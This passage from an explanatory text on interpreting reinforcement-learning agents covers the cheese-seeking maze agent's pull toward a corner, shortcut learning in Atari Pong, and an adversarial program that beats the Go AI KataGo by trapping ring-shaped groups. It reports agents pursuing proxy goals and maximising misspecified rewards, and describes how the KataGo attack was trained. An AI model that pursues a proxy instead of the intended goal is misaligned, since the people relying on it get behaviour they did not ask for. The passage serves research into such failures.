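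These figures are per-step averages, not success rates. If the geometric mean on a ten-step route is 0.647, the probability of walking it without a wrong move is 0.647¹⁰, or about 1.3 percent. With 0.695 it is about 2.6 percent. The mouse may still arrive after a pause or a wrong turn, so its chance of reaching the target is higher than this. Editing ten more channels raises the average only slightly, but would roughly double the chance of a perfect walk of that length.

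Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network also tracks the cheese in ways they did not find. Similarly, in CoinRun, agents still avoided most saws after Hilton and colleagues removed the buzzsaw feature from the weights. Another possible explanation is that the edits only crudely imitate what the eleven channels normally contain, since one large number in a grid differs from the pattern that real cheese produces. Copying the full pattern of all eleven channels from a maze with cheese on the target square would help distinguish these explanations.

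The eleven channels also differ in their effects. Editing channel 88 had much the same effect as editing channel 55, but channel 42 influenced the mouse only in certain parts of the maze. In some tests the researchers used only the seven channels they called effective, which left out channel 42 and three others.

### Subtracting the cheese

Mini and colleagues also changed all 32,768 activations at once. They ran the network with the mouse at its starting square, with and without cheese, and subtracted one set of activations from the other to obtain a "cheese vector":

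cheese vector = activations with cheese − activations without cheese

They then subtracted this fixed vector from the network's activations at every later step in the same maze. This must work at the starting square, because the subtraction restores the activations for a maze without cheese. But the activations change when the mouse moves, so the same vector might not have worked at other squares.

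In 100 mazes, subtracting the cheese vector greatly reduced the probability that the agent would turn towards the cheese at the decision square. Random numbers of similar size made the agent's behaviour incoherent, so the effect was not due to general disruption. But adding the cheese vector did not make the agent more likely to go towards the cheese.

Grietzer proposed that subtracting the vector prevents the network from detecting cheese at one place. Adding the vector would then have little effect, because the network already detects the cheese. The hypothesis also predicts that a vector from one maze should work in another if the cheese is in the same place. Such vectors did work, provided the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze. In many mazes the edited agent behaved exactly as if the researchers had removed the cheese, but in a few it did not, so the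 hypothesis is incomplete.

The researchers had described channel 55 as part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese. A reader objected that it might only encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is. Turner replied that he used "motivation" to mean any part of the computation that draws the agent to a location that depends on where the cheese is, so changing the believed location would count as changing the motivation. The two descriptions are compatible under that definition, but the difference between belief and motivation still matters when tracing a failure, as it did with the Minecraft villager.

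The experiments support the reader's description. The vector stopped working when the cheese was more than a few squares away, whereas one that weakened the desire for cheese in general should work wherever the cheese is. The edits to channel 55 likewise changed where the mouse went without making it prefer cheese to the corner in general.

### The pull towards the corner

In the mazes where the agent fails, the eleven channels still track the cheese. Its failures must therefore depend on how the later layers use that information and on whatever draws the agent to the corner. Mini and colleagues did not find the source of that pull, but they could strengthen it. They edited a maze so that its path extended to the extreme top-right square, then subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the edited one. Adding the difference, a "top-right vector", to the network's activations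 made the agent more likely to head for the corner. Turner found that when this vector was combined with the cheese vector, the agent ignored the cheese and was drawn to the corner at the same time.

Subtracting the top-right vector did not make the agent less likely to go to the corner. If the vector had captured the cause of the failures, subtracting it should have reduced them. The vector may represent only the extra attraction of an open path to the extreme corner, and most of the original mazes have no such path.

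In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) studied the same network and tried to describe the pull more precisely. In a maze without cheese, the network gave "up" a probability of more than 80 percent, which could mean a preference for the corner or just for moving up. To separate these explanations, they built a maze where the mouse could go up or take a route to the left that brought it closer to its destination. It went left with 96 percent probability, so a simple preference for "up" cannot explain its behaviour. With cheese at the bottom left, it moved right with 69 percent probability.

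They also considered whether the agent uses the corner as a stopping point on its way to the cheese. If so, it should turn towards the cheese after reaching the corner. When they placed the mouse in the corner, it moved down with a probability of about 51 percent and left, towards the cheese, with a probability of less than 10 percent. This counts against the idea, but each of these tests used a single hand-made maze. The regression by Mini and colleagues suggests that an agent's response to one maze may depend heavily on where the cheese is.

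Picking channels by eye can miss information that appears only when channels are examined together, as Trim and Grayston found in the early layers. When they looked at the first layer one channel at a time, none seemed to single out the mouse or the cheese. They then grouped positions in the picture by their values across all 64 channels, and both stood out. The same method gave no interpretable result at the layer containing channel 55, so it could not show whether Mini and colleagues had overlooked anything there.

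A follow-up from July 2023, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, came closer to locating the pull toward the corner by starting from the network's output. It compared two mazes that differed in one wall, so that the way to the cheese led up in one and right in the other. Channel 121 in the last convolutional layer responded strongly only when the way led up. The study then collected 1,000 mazes in which the cheese was outside the training region and this channel was highly active at the decision square. The mouse went up in 95 percent of them, but the way to the cheese led up in only 39 percent. In the rest, the upward path led to the corner. When the cheese was inside the training region and the channel was highly active, the way to the cheese led up in more than 99 percent of mazes.

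Channel 121 thus seems to signal "go up", and the later layers respond to it the same way whether the path leads to the cheese or the corner. When the author set the channel to zero in 1,000 smaller mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, the mouse found the cheese in 52 percent of them, up from 40 percent.

This confirms that the channel makes the mouse go up, but it is weaker evidence about the pull toward the corner. When the cheese is at the bottom right, going up is usually a mistake, so suppressing any "up" signal would help. The same edit should hurt when the cheese is at the top left. The author also found a matching channel for "right", channel 73, and zeroing it should help in those mazes. If both predictions held, the channels would be general direction signals, and the pull would have to come from earlier layers, where the network chooses the path that these channels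 then indicate.

The author guesses that the agent first learned to go to the corner and only later learned to go for the cheese, and that training stopped before the old habit had disappeared. This could be tested by saving copies of the network at different points in training and running them in mazes where the cheese is away from the corner. If the guess is right, early copies should nearly always go to the corner.

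Experiments by Brown and Young make the guess more plausible. When they trained agents on two goals in succession, a feature that both goals shared became more attractive, while the second goal's new feature gained less than it would have without the overlap. Reversing the order of the goals could change the agent's final preferences considerably. By analogy, if the maze agent was drawn to the corner early in training, it could have been slower to become attracted to cheese, since going to the corner already earned most of the reward. But Brown and Young varied colours and shapes in separate training stages, whereas the maze agent had a single stage in which cheese and corner always went together.

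They also tried to predict such preferences from the training history alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, represents an agent by a few numbers, such as how strongly each colour or shape attracts it. It simulates training by repeatedly adjusting these numbers in the direction that would earn more reward, then uses the result to predict which of two objects the agent will choose. The predictions matched their agents' choices well, even for kinds of training history that the method had not been fitted to. Such a model could suggest in advance that an agent will be drawn to a corner, whereas the regression on distances predicts in which mazes the agent will follow that attraction. Neither method identifies which part of the network is responsible for the behaviour.

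Automated methods may reduce the need to pick out channels by eye. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to split the activations of an agent that must learn from feedback which shapes belong in which buckets. Some of the features matched specific actions under specific rules. The main evidence is this match with the agent's behaviour, which is comparable to what Mini and colleagues had when they had noticed channel 55 following the cheese but had not yet edited the channel.

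## Atari agents and misleading saliency maps

The maze researchers tested their account of channel 55 by changing its activations. Researchers who study Atari agents have more often relied on saliency maps alone. Atari games are the most widely used benchmark in reinforcement learning, and many are so simple that a saliency map seems to explain a move at a glance, but in Pong the maps made a fragile strategy look sound.

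### Blurring the screen patch by patch

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, introduced a method called perturbation saliency. It blurs one small patch of the screen, measures how much the network's output changes, and repeats this across the whole screen. If I is the current frame and A is a blurred copy of it, the altered frame is

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

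where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. M is a mask of numbers between 0 and 1, highest at the chosen spot and falling off within a few pixels, so I′ is blurry there and sharp elsewhere. The saliency of the spot is

S = ½ ‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²

where u is the list of numbers, one per action, that the network converts into action probabilities. The double bars mean squaring the change in each number and adding up the results. A second map does the same for the value estimate, with S = ½ (V(I) − V(I′))². The frames measured 80 by 80 pixels and the researchers tested every fifth pixel in each direction, which makes 256 blurred copies per frame.

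The saliency method blurs patches of the image because covering a patch with a grey square would add edges and a colour that the network might respond to. Blurring the ball in Pong mostly makes its position less certain.

Suppose the numbers for "up", "down" and "stay" are 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1, and blurring the ball changes them to 1.0, 1.5 and 0.1. The saliency is ½ (1 + 1) = 1, and the probability of "up" falls from 73 to 33 percent. If the blur instead raised all three numbers by 1, the saliency would be higher, at 1.5, but the probabilities would not change, because they depend only on the differences between the numbers. Greydanus and colleagues used these numbers instead of the probabilities because the maps came out sharper. Squaring the changes also hides whether a number rose or fell, so a bright patch doesn't show which action it favoured. Unlike the shares from integrated gradients,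 the saliency scores do not add up to the output.

The method did pass one useful check. The researchers trained agents to copy an expert player's moves and encoded the expert's most probable action in a few "hint" pixels at the top of the screen, while control agents got random hint pixels. Both kinds played at least as well as people, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching, but the maps clearly showed which agents relied on the hints. Of 31 students who watched both kinds play Breakout, 35.5 percent picked the control agent as having the more robust strategy, rising to 58.1 percent when they also saw the maps.

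### Two accounts of Pong

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, and scores when the opponent misses. Greydanus and colleagues trained an agent that beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95 percent of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. After watching it play, they thought the agent lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top.

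As the ball approached, however, the maps highlighted almost nothing except the agent's own paddle, not even the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent had overfitted to this opponent, learning a precise series of moves that worked because the ball and the opponent always behaved in the same way.

The agent may plausibly be repeating a fixed series of moves instead of tracking the ball, but the map is weak evidence for this. The agent's network had a memory, and the researchers blurred only the current frame. A ball moves in a straight line between bounces, so a network that remembers the last few frames can estimate its position even when one frame is blurry. An agent that tracked the ball closely could therefore produce the same map. Nudging the ball in mid-flight would distinguish the two explanations, because an agent repeating fixed moves should miss it.

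After the winning shot, the ball became the most salient object. Greydanus and colleagues thought this made sense because neither paddle could affect the outcome any more. But in that case the agent's actions could not affect the outcome either, so a high score on the policy's saliency map does not mean that the agent's choice matters.

Another agent's behaviour is better evidence for a memorised routine. Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata (2019), in *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games*, trained a Pong agent that won all 100 test games 21–0. After the opening rally, it scored every point the same way, hitting the ball once and then retreating to the lower right corner.

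Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, obtained quite different saliency maps from their own Pong agents. These maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would hope. A good player needs to know where the ball is going, where its own paddle is, and where the other paddle is to hit the ball past the opponent.

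The researchers found the flaw by building an agent whose decisions a person can read. It receives a list of the objects on the screen, calculates relations between them, such as distances, and chooses its action with a decision tree. In a typical Pong position, the tree based the move on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

This works because the opponent is programmed to always move towards the height of the ball, with a small delay, so the height of its paddle indicates the height of the ball. Delfosse and colleagues recorded 100,000 frames of random play and found a 99.6 percent correlation between the two heights. The ball also flickers, which makes the opponent's paddle the more reliable cue.

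The researchers then made the opponent invisible but let it play on as before. The ball was still visible, but the scores of both the readable agents and the ordinary neural networks fell to the level of random play. The saliency maps had correctly shown that the opponent's paddle mattered, but they could not show whether an agent was tracking the paddle to aim past it or to find the ball.

The researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the readable agent. It scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, about the same as before (17.2), and could also play against the invisible opponent. Agents that received extra reward for keeping their paddle level with the ball did not rely on the opponent either.

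### The lazy enemy

Making the opponent invisible might disrupt the network's play simply because it leaves an empty space that the network never encountered in training. Another test, the "lazy enemy" version, keeps every object on the screen. The opponent stands still after returning the ball and moves again only once the agent has hit it back, so the opponent's paddle no longer shows where the ball will arrive.

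The source code of the Atari games is not public, so *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) makes the change by editing the console's memory while the game runs. Whenever the ball travels towards the agent, the program overwrites the opponent's vertical position with its earlier value. The game stores this position in two places and restores one of them at the next step, so the program has to overwrite the other.

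An agent's score in Pong is its points minus the opponent's. An agent trained with the PPO algorithm on ordinary Pong scored 16.0 on that game but −12.6 on the lazy-enemy version. Agents trained on the lazy-enemy version from the start reached 18.1, so it is no harder to learn.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with more kinds of agent. The table's last column gives the change as a share of the player's original lead over random play, which scores −20.6.

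| Player | Ordinary Pong | Lazy enemy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 | −86% |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 | −89% |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 | −93% |
| C51 | 5 | −13 | −70% |
| PPO | 18 | −15 | −85% |
| PPO with object masks | 18 | 12 | −16% |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 | −10% |
| People | −15.2 | −12.2 | +55% |

The names in capitals are training methods. The first four estimate the return of each action and choose the action with the highest estimate, while PPO and IMPALA train a policy directly. The agent with object masks received pictures with the background removed.

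Five of the seven agents lost most of their lead. The other two did not, although they could also see the opponent's paddle throughout, so the shortcut is not inevitable. One of them, IMPALA, was a weaker player to begin with, and nobody has established why it held up. Blüml and colleagues suggest that its way of collecting and correcting training data may have helped.

People gained only three points, which looks like a large improvement as a percentage because they started so close to random play. Even against the lazy enemy, they lost badly and scored only slightly better than the agents whose play had collapsed.

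### Simplified games for agents and people

The lazy enemy is one of more than 224 variations in HackAtari, which by 2025 covered over 33 games. Blüml and colleagues tested agents on 32 variations of 17 games, most of them meant to be easier than the original or to differ only in appearance. Every type of agent did worse on average. The readable decision-tree agents lost the least, about 20 percent overall. IMPALA still outperformed expert human players on average, but it lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games that were also tested on people.

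In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road. With all the cars stopped, it only has to walk across, yet the average DQN score fell from 27 to 0 and PPO's from 31 to about 8. In Space Invaders, moving the player's shields three pixels to the right cut DQN's score from 4,173 to 475, while PPO's fell only from 1,406 to 1,158.

Agents that receive objects instead of raw pictures coped much better with changes of colour. In Boxing, painting the player red reduced the ordinary PPO agent's score from 99 points to −1, while the score of the agent with object masks fell only from 94 to 80. But the object-based agents also often failed when the rules or movements changed.

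For the human comparison, 128 people each played one of 15 games. They practised for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and the variation for 15. Average scores rose from the original to the variation in 13 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars that constantly chase the player, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where it changes the maze.

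Everyone played the variation last, so some of the improvement may come from practice. People could also keep learning during those 15 minutes, while the agents' networks were fixed. Letting half the participants start with the variation would show how much the order matters. The study was mainly meant to check that most of the variations are not harder for people, and its results do support that.

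### A shortcut or poor adaptation

Blüml and colleagues point out that a lower score in a changed game does not prove that an agent learned the wrong thing, since the agent may just be bad at adapting. They raise this objection to earlier tests that made games harder, and argue that simplified games avoid the problem. They reason that if people do as well or better in the simplified version, an agent that fails there must have learned to choose its actions for the wrong reasons.

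When an agent fails on a simplified version of a game, added difficulty can't be the cause, but unfamiliarity can. A row of stationary cars is easy for a person but unlike anything in the agent's training. An agent that had learned a sensible rule, such as waiting for the next car to pass, might wait forever.

Kangaroo is an even clearer example. The player is a mother kangaroo who has to climb to her captive joey while monkeys attack her. When the researchers removed the monkeys and falling coconuts, PPO's score fell from 13,525 to 0. But in the HackAtari study, PPO agents scored 0 in this safe version even when they had trained on it. The ordinary game also gives more points for punching monkeys than for reaching the joey, so removing the monkeys takes away the agent's main source of points. These facts explain the zero without a hidden cue. The agent had learned to do what earned the most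 points, so the fault lies in the reward, as it does with the agent that jumps on the spot for points.

The evidence that agents use a shortcut is much stronger in Pong. The position of the opponent's paddle predicts the ball's height, the decision tree visibly uses it, and agents can learn to play without it. For the ordinary neural networks, though, the evidence is still mainly a drop in score, which does not show where the agent's paddle went.

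To test whether the agent uses the opponent's paddle as a shortcut or is only confused by the unfamiliar scene, an analyst could set that paddle to a random height in each rally, independently of the ball, and record where the agent moves. An agent that uses the shortcut should go to the height the opponent's paddle suggests and miss in a predictable direction. If the agent is only confused, its errors should not follow the opponent. Small displacements would be best, because they keep the picture close to those from training.

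The analyst could also run a control by making an equally odd change to something that carries no information about the ball, such as the displayed score. If the agent plays just as badly, unfamiliarity is the better explanation. The same approach would work in Freeway, where the analyst could slow the cars gradually and check whether the chicken waits longer and longer for them to pass.

### Claims drawn from the maps

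Years before the Pong shortcut came to light, *Exploratory Not Explanatory* gave a more general warning about saliency maps. It surveyed 90 papers that cited one of four kinds of saliency method and found 11 that used the maps as evidence about how agents behave. Those 11 papers made 46 claims, all of which relied on reading bright areas as what the agent was focusing on. Forty of the claims also explained the agent's behaviour, but only three of the 46 came with any further experiment.

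Eight of the 46 claims, including the one about the Pong agent and its paddle, come from Greydanus and colleagues, and none of them was tested in a further experiment. Another paper claimed that an agent in the submarine game Seaquest noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy. The survey criticises this claim because it is unclear what could prove it false. One could test it by replacing the diver with an enemy in the same frame. If the agent confuses the two, its action probabilities should hardly change.

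Few claims based on saliency maps have been tested, though a test can be easy to run. Annasamy and Sycara suspected from their saliency maps that an agent had memorised positions in Ms. Pac-Man, so they put an extra pellet right beside a path it had taken in training. The agent went past the pellet and continued with its old moves.

The researchers who conducted the survey then tested three claims using versions of Breakout and Amidar in which they could move objects or change the score directly. Blurring pixels, by contrast, produces images that the game could never show.

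In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Good agents often open a tunnel through the wall, so that the ball bounces behind it and scores quickly. The tunnel tends to be bright on saliency maps, and researchers had inferred that agents learn to aim at it. If so, the tunnel should stay bright when the whole wall moves sideways. But it became fainter when the wall moved left and brighter when the wall moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original saliency pattern.

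The brightness thus depended heavily on where the tunnel was. The experiment undermines the map as evidence that the agent aims at tunnels, but it does not rule out that the agent does so, because it measured the maps and not the agent's shots. Counting how often the ball enters the moved tunnel would test this directly.

In Amidar, a game like Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as bright on the saliency map as the player's own figure, possibly because the agent used the score to track its position along a memorised route. The researchers changed the displayed number in four ways: fixing it, counting it down from 3,000, setting it to random values, and resetting it to zero every so often. The agent collected less reward in all four cases, usually because it died early, so the score did affect its play. But the brightness of the score stayed nearly the same across the four changes. Its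 correlation with the loss of reward was between 0.04 and 0.27, so the map was little help in predicting that loss.

The last claim was that Amidar agents watch for nearby enemies, since enemies looked brighter on saliency maps when they were close. Perturbation saliency showed a weak relationship of this kind in ordinary play, with correlations between distance and brightness from −0.19 to −0.32 for the five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13, with no consistent direction. The original pattern may have come from something else associated with closeness, such as the part of the maze where enemies tend to meet the player.

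The survey recommends using saliency maps to suggest explanations and experiments to test them. Work by Greydanus and colleagues is a good example of the first step. The saliency maps for their weaker Ms. Pac-Man agents showed no sign that the agents were tracking the ghosts. This prompted the researchers to check the reward, and they found that it included no penalty for being caught. Retraining the agents with such a penalty would have tested whether its absence explained their behavior.

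### Suffocation in Seaquest

Researchers can also apply saliency maps to the moments before an agent dies. In Seaquest, the player's submarine has to surface regularly for oxygen, and a bar at the bottom of the screen shows how much is left. Weitkamp and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to the last frames before an agent suffocated. Grad-CAM uses gradients to weight the channels of the last convolutional layer by their effect on the chosen action, then combines them into a heatmap. The heatmaps never strongly highlighted the oxygen bar, and the researchers suggested that the agent might not have connected an empty bar with the end of the game.

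This is a reasonable guess, but a dark area on such a map is poor evidence that the network doesn't use what is there. A plain gradient, unlike integrated gradients, can miss an input that matters.

Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found the same weakness in a different agent using another method. They generated new game states that would produce a chosen response in the agent, rather than explaining frames from recorded play.

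The method starts with 10,000 frames from the agent's play. One network learns to compress each frame into a short code, and another learns to redraw the frame from that code. Training penalises visual differences between the original and redrawn frames, differences in how the agent responds to them, and codes that stray far from a standard bell-shaped distribution. Visual differences count more in areas that are salient to the agent, because otherwise a tiny object such as the ball in Pong might vanish from the redrawn frame with almost no penalty.

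The analyst then chooses a target, and the program adjusts a code step by step until the redrawn picture meets it. The target may be a state in which the agent gives a particular action a high value, or one in which even its best action looks bad. For the latter, the program minimises

T = Σ q_i e^{βq_i} / Σ e^{βq_i}

where q_i is the agent's value for action i and β is a positive number. This is a weighted average in which the highest value counts most. With two actions worth 1 and 3 and β = 2, it is 2.96, almost the maximum. Unlike the maximum itself, it changes smoothly, which suits a search by small steps.

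For each action in Seaquest, the researchers looked for states in which the agent valued that action highly. Whatever the action, many of the resulting pictures showed very little oxygen. The only sensible action when oxygen is that low is to move up, so they suspected that the agent had not learned to surface. They watched it play several times and found that it died mainly from suffocation, not collisions. This is one of the three claims in the survey that have further evidence.

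The pictures alone would have been less convincing. If the agent often ran out of oxygen, many of the 10,000 frames would have shown a low bar, and the generator might have drawn one regardless of the target. Generated pictures can also leave out details that matter. When agents played from redrawn frames, the Pong agent still scored its usual 14, but the Q*bert agent's score fell from 64 to 31.

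Watching the deaths showed that the agent fails to surface, but not why. The network may not detect the oxygen bar, or it may detect it but assign too low a value to going up. To find out, an analyst could redraw the bar as full or empty in otherwise identical frames and compare the action values. HackAtari offers a simpler check, a version of Seaquest in which the oxygen never runs out. An agent that ignores the bar should play that version exactly as before but live longer.

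## Why the Go program KataGo loses groups that form a ring

Rupprecht and colleagues searched for failures by generating game screens. Another way is to train a second program solely to beat the first. Wang, Gleave and colleagues did this with KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). KataGo was then the strongest publicly available Go program and far stronger than any human player. Their program wins nearly every game against KataGo, usually by capturing one huge group of stones that KataGo has joined into a ring. The program otherwise plays so badly that a novice can beat it.

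### Groups, liberties and tree search

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe because the opponent cannot fill both at once. Players call a group dead if it can no longer avoid capture, even if its stones are still on the board. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

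Many fights in Go are races in which two groups surround each other, neither has two eyes, and the first to run out of liberties is captured.

KataGo's network receives the position and outputs a policy and a value estimate, here the probability of winning. Before each move, the program uses both in a tree search. It follows a line of promising moves until it reaches a position it has not yet examined, evaluates that position with the network, and updates its estimates for the moves along the line. Each pass through these steps is called a visit, and more visits usually mean stronger play. The network trains on games that KataGo plays against itself. The policy learns to imitate the outcome of the search, and the value estimate learns to predict who won.

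Without any search, the version of KataGo that Wang and colleagues attacked is about as strong as a top-100 European player. They estimate that with 4,096 search visits per move, it is much stronger than the best human players.

### Training an attacker against a frozen KataGo

The attacker learned in much the same way as KataGo, but it played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself. It trained only on its own moves, since imitating KataGo's moves would not teach it to beat KataGo. An ordinary tree search assumes that the opponent chooses moves the way the searching program does. KataGo and the attacker choose moves differently, so the attacker's search took KataGo's replies from KataGo's own policy. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights.

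A new, random network loses practically every game against KataGo, so it has difficulty learning how to win. Wang and colleagues therefore started the attacker against an early version from KataGo's training. Whenever the attacker won often enough, they moved it on to a later version, and eventually to versions that searched more.

A game of Go ends when both players pass. In the first training run, the attacker learned to get KataGo to pass in positions that the scoring rules counted as a loss for KataGo. The attacker won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search. After its last move, KataGo still estimated its own chance of winning at above 99.5 percent.

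Wang and colleagues tested whether passing caused these losses by adding a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The attacker then lost all 1,600 test games. The test is convincing because the rule affected only KataGo's passing and left its playing strength about the same.

They then trained another attacker against the patched program, using about 14 percent of the computation that had gone into training KataGo. This attacker captures rings, and it also beats KataGo without the patch:

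| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The attacker used only 600 visits per move. At ten million visits, KataGo needs over an hour per move on a good home computer. The last two rows cover only 50 games each, so the drop from 82 to 72 percent could be chance, but the drop from 97.3 percent is too large to be chance.

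If the attacker were simply better at Go than KataGo, its wins would not be evidence of a specific weakness. To rule this out, one of the researchers, a Go novice, played the attacker and won by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The attacker also played more than 2,300 games on a public server, where it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's grade. In these games its search still predicted opponents' replies as if KataGo were playing them, which may have weakened it, though Wang and colleagues doubt this mattered much.

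People can learn the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program on the same server, without help from a computer. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. By contrast, when the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 with a cautious territorial style, he received a two-stone head start, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports that the Chinese champion Ke Jie described the weakness in a livestream a month later and said that people can beat the best programs by "playing dumb", even when they give away nine stones.

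### A lost game, move by move

Wang and colleagues analysed one typical game in detail. KataGo played black with 1,600 visits per move, and the attacker played white.

The attacker made poor moves from the start, and KataGo's estimated chance of winning passed 90 percent before move 10. At move 20, the attacker began to build a small square group in one quarter of the board. This group was dead by normal standards. Elsewhere the attacker stayed close to the edges, so KataGo took control of the rest of the centre.

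At move 74, the attacker, playing white, started to use its "dead" stones. Over more than a hundred moves it surrounded KataGo's black stones in the top left, while KataGo connected them into a closed loop around the small white group.

At move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring and kept its huge lead. Wang and colleagues think that someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found a move that saved it. KataGo didn't, and after that nothing could save the group. The game went on for another 109 moves, but KataGo had no chance of recovering.

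Move 189 is the decisive step under the definition in *Apprentice* because no later play could have avoided the loss. But the trap took over a hundred moves to build, and KataGo could have escaped it at many earlier points. Correcting move 189 would have saved this game but would not explain why KataGo let the position arise.

KataGo's wins against the attacker are weak evidence that it detected the danger. The researchers examined ten games that the attacker lost, and in all of them the attacker had built a ring or a ring with one stone missing. In four, the attacker could have captured the ring, at once or on its next turn, but did not. In the other six, KataGo broke out, but mostly with moves that would also be a normal way to finish a game it was winning.

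### Value estimates over the game

In games the attacker wins, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game. The estimate then collapses, often one move before the capture.

Wang and colleagues used the binary cross-entropy loss to measure the error in KataGo's predictions of who would win. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability KataGo gave to the actual result. If KataGo gives itself a 99 percent chance of winning and loses, p is 0.01 and the loss is 4.6. The loss is 0.69 for an even guess and 0.01 for a correct prediction made with 99 percent confidence. The researchers calculated the loss at each move for KataGo with 4,096 visits and averaged it over many games.

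In the games that KataGo lost, the curve stays high for most of the game and comes down close to the level of ordinary self-play only 40 to 50 moves before the end. This is consistent with the collapse one move before the capture, because games often continue long after the ring is captured. Averaging also hides how abrupt the collapse is, because sudden drops at different times in different games produce a gradual slope. In some games the estimate swings back and forth several times before it settles on a loss.

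The loss can be high even when KataGo judged the position correctly. At move 100 of the game described above, black was winning, provided that it played well from then on. The prediction of a win was wrong because KataGo would later fail to defend the ring. The position was lost only after move 189, so any estimate of 99 percent after that point misjudged the position. The curve combines both kinds of error. To separate them, an analyst could let a strong human player take over from KataGo at different moves and see from which positions black can still win.

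The gap between the last chance and the capture averaged 6.4 moves in 25 of the attacker's wins against KataGo playing with little search.

Hilton and colleagues searched for value errors in CoinRun by flagging moments when successive value estimates disagree. This method would find the collapse in KataGo's estimates but not its cause, because the estimates agree closely for a hundred moves or more, until the program detects the capture.

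### Two positions that differ by one stone

To find out where the network goes wrong, Wang and colleagues compared pairs of nearly identical positions. In one pair, taken from a real game, changing the colour of one stone breaks the ring. The change affects the score by at most one point and doesn't alter the best next moves or any group's fate or liberties. A good player would therefore evaluate both boards the same way, but many versions of KataGo evaluate them very differently.

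This experiment avoids the ambiguity in the prediction-loss curve because it uses a single position and does not depend on later mistakes. It also shows that the closed loop matters, not only the group's size or the number of stones around it.

The researchers then ran the network on both boards without search and compared the activations. Each layer has 256 channels, each covering the whole board. At layer 25 the activations were fairly similar. At layer 26, two or three channels differed strongly across the entire board, most clearly the two labelled M4 and K15. They repeated the comparison with other pairs:

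| Pair of positions | Effect of the small change | Difference in M4 and K15 |
|---|---|---|
| Real game, ring doomed | Breaks the ring | Strong |
| Constructed board, ring doomed | Breaks the ring | Strong |
| Adapted game, ring safe | Opens the ring | Visible but fainter |
| Same game, ring already broken | Leaves it broken | Nothing unusual |

The last row is a control. It shows that the two channels do not react to just any change of a stone.

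The researchers also compared the original network with a later one whose training included ring positions added by KataGo's developer, David Wu. Given the same ring, the two networks' activations again differed most clearly in those channels at layer 26. The extra training had therefore changed those activations in much the same way as breaking the ring.

This is a good lead, but it does not yet explain how the network misjudges rings, because the channels could carry the network's overall estimate of who is winning. Breaking a doomed ring changes that estimate a lot, and retraining might too. If the ring is safe, KataGo is winning on both boards, so the estimate should change less, and in the control it should hardly change at all. The sign of the activations also depends on whose turn it is, as expected if they showed how well the player to move is doing. All the results in the table fit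 this explanation as well as they fit a ring detector.

To separate KataGo's mistake from its resulting judgment of who wins, an analyst could test ordinary positions without rings in which one stone decides the game. If M4 and K15 differ just as strongly there, they reflect only the judgment.

The error may also begin earlier in the network. The largest differences between the original and the retrained network start to grow after about layer 11 and become pronounced around layer 16, especially around layers 21 and 22. Wang and colleagues therefore say that the channels at layer 26 may not be the root cause, and suggest them as a place for interventions. One could copy the two channels from the broken-ring board into the run on the ring board, as Mini and colleagues did with their cheese channels. But if this corrected the estimate, the reason could still be that the copied channels already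 contained the correct verdict. Copying channels from earlier layers would be more informative.

### Would more search help?

KataGo may lose these groups partly because it does not look far enough ahead, as more search helps it find a correct move. Pelrine took ten lost games and found the last position in each from which KataGo, playing with 1,600 visits, could still have won. KataGo ranked a correct move first in two of the ten positions with 5,000 visits, five with 50,000 and eight with 500,000.

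More search also protects KataGo from simpler traps. About two fifths of the way through its training, the attacker was winning by capturing large groups that were mostly not rings. KataGo could usually escape these traps until the capturing move. The attacker beat KataGo this way when KataGo played without search, but won almost no games when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

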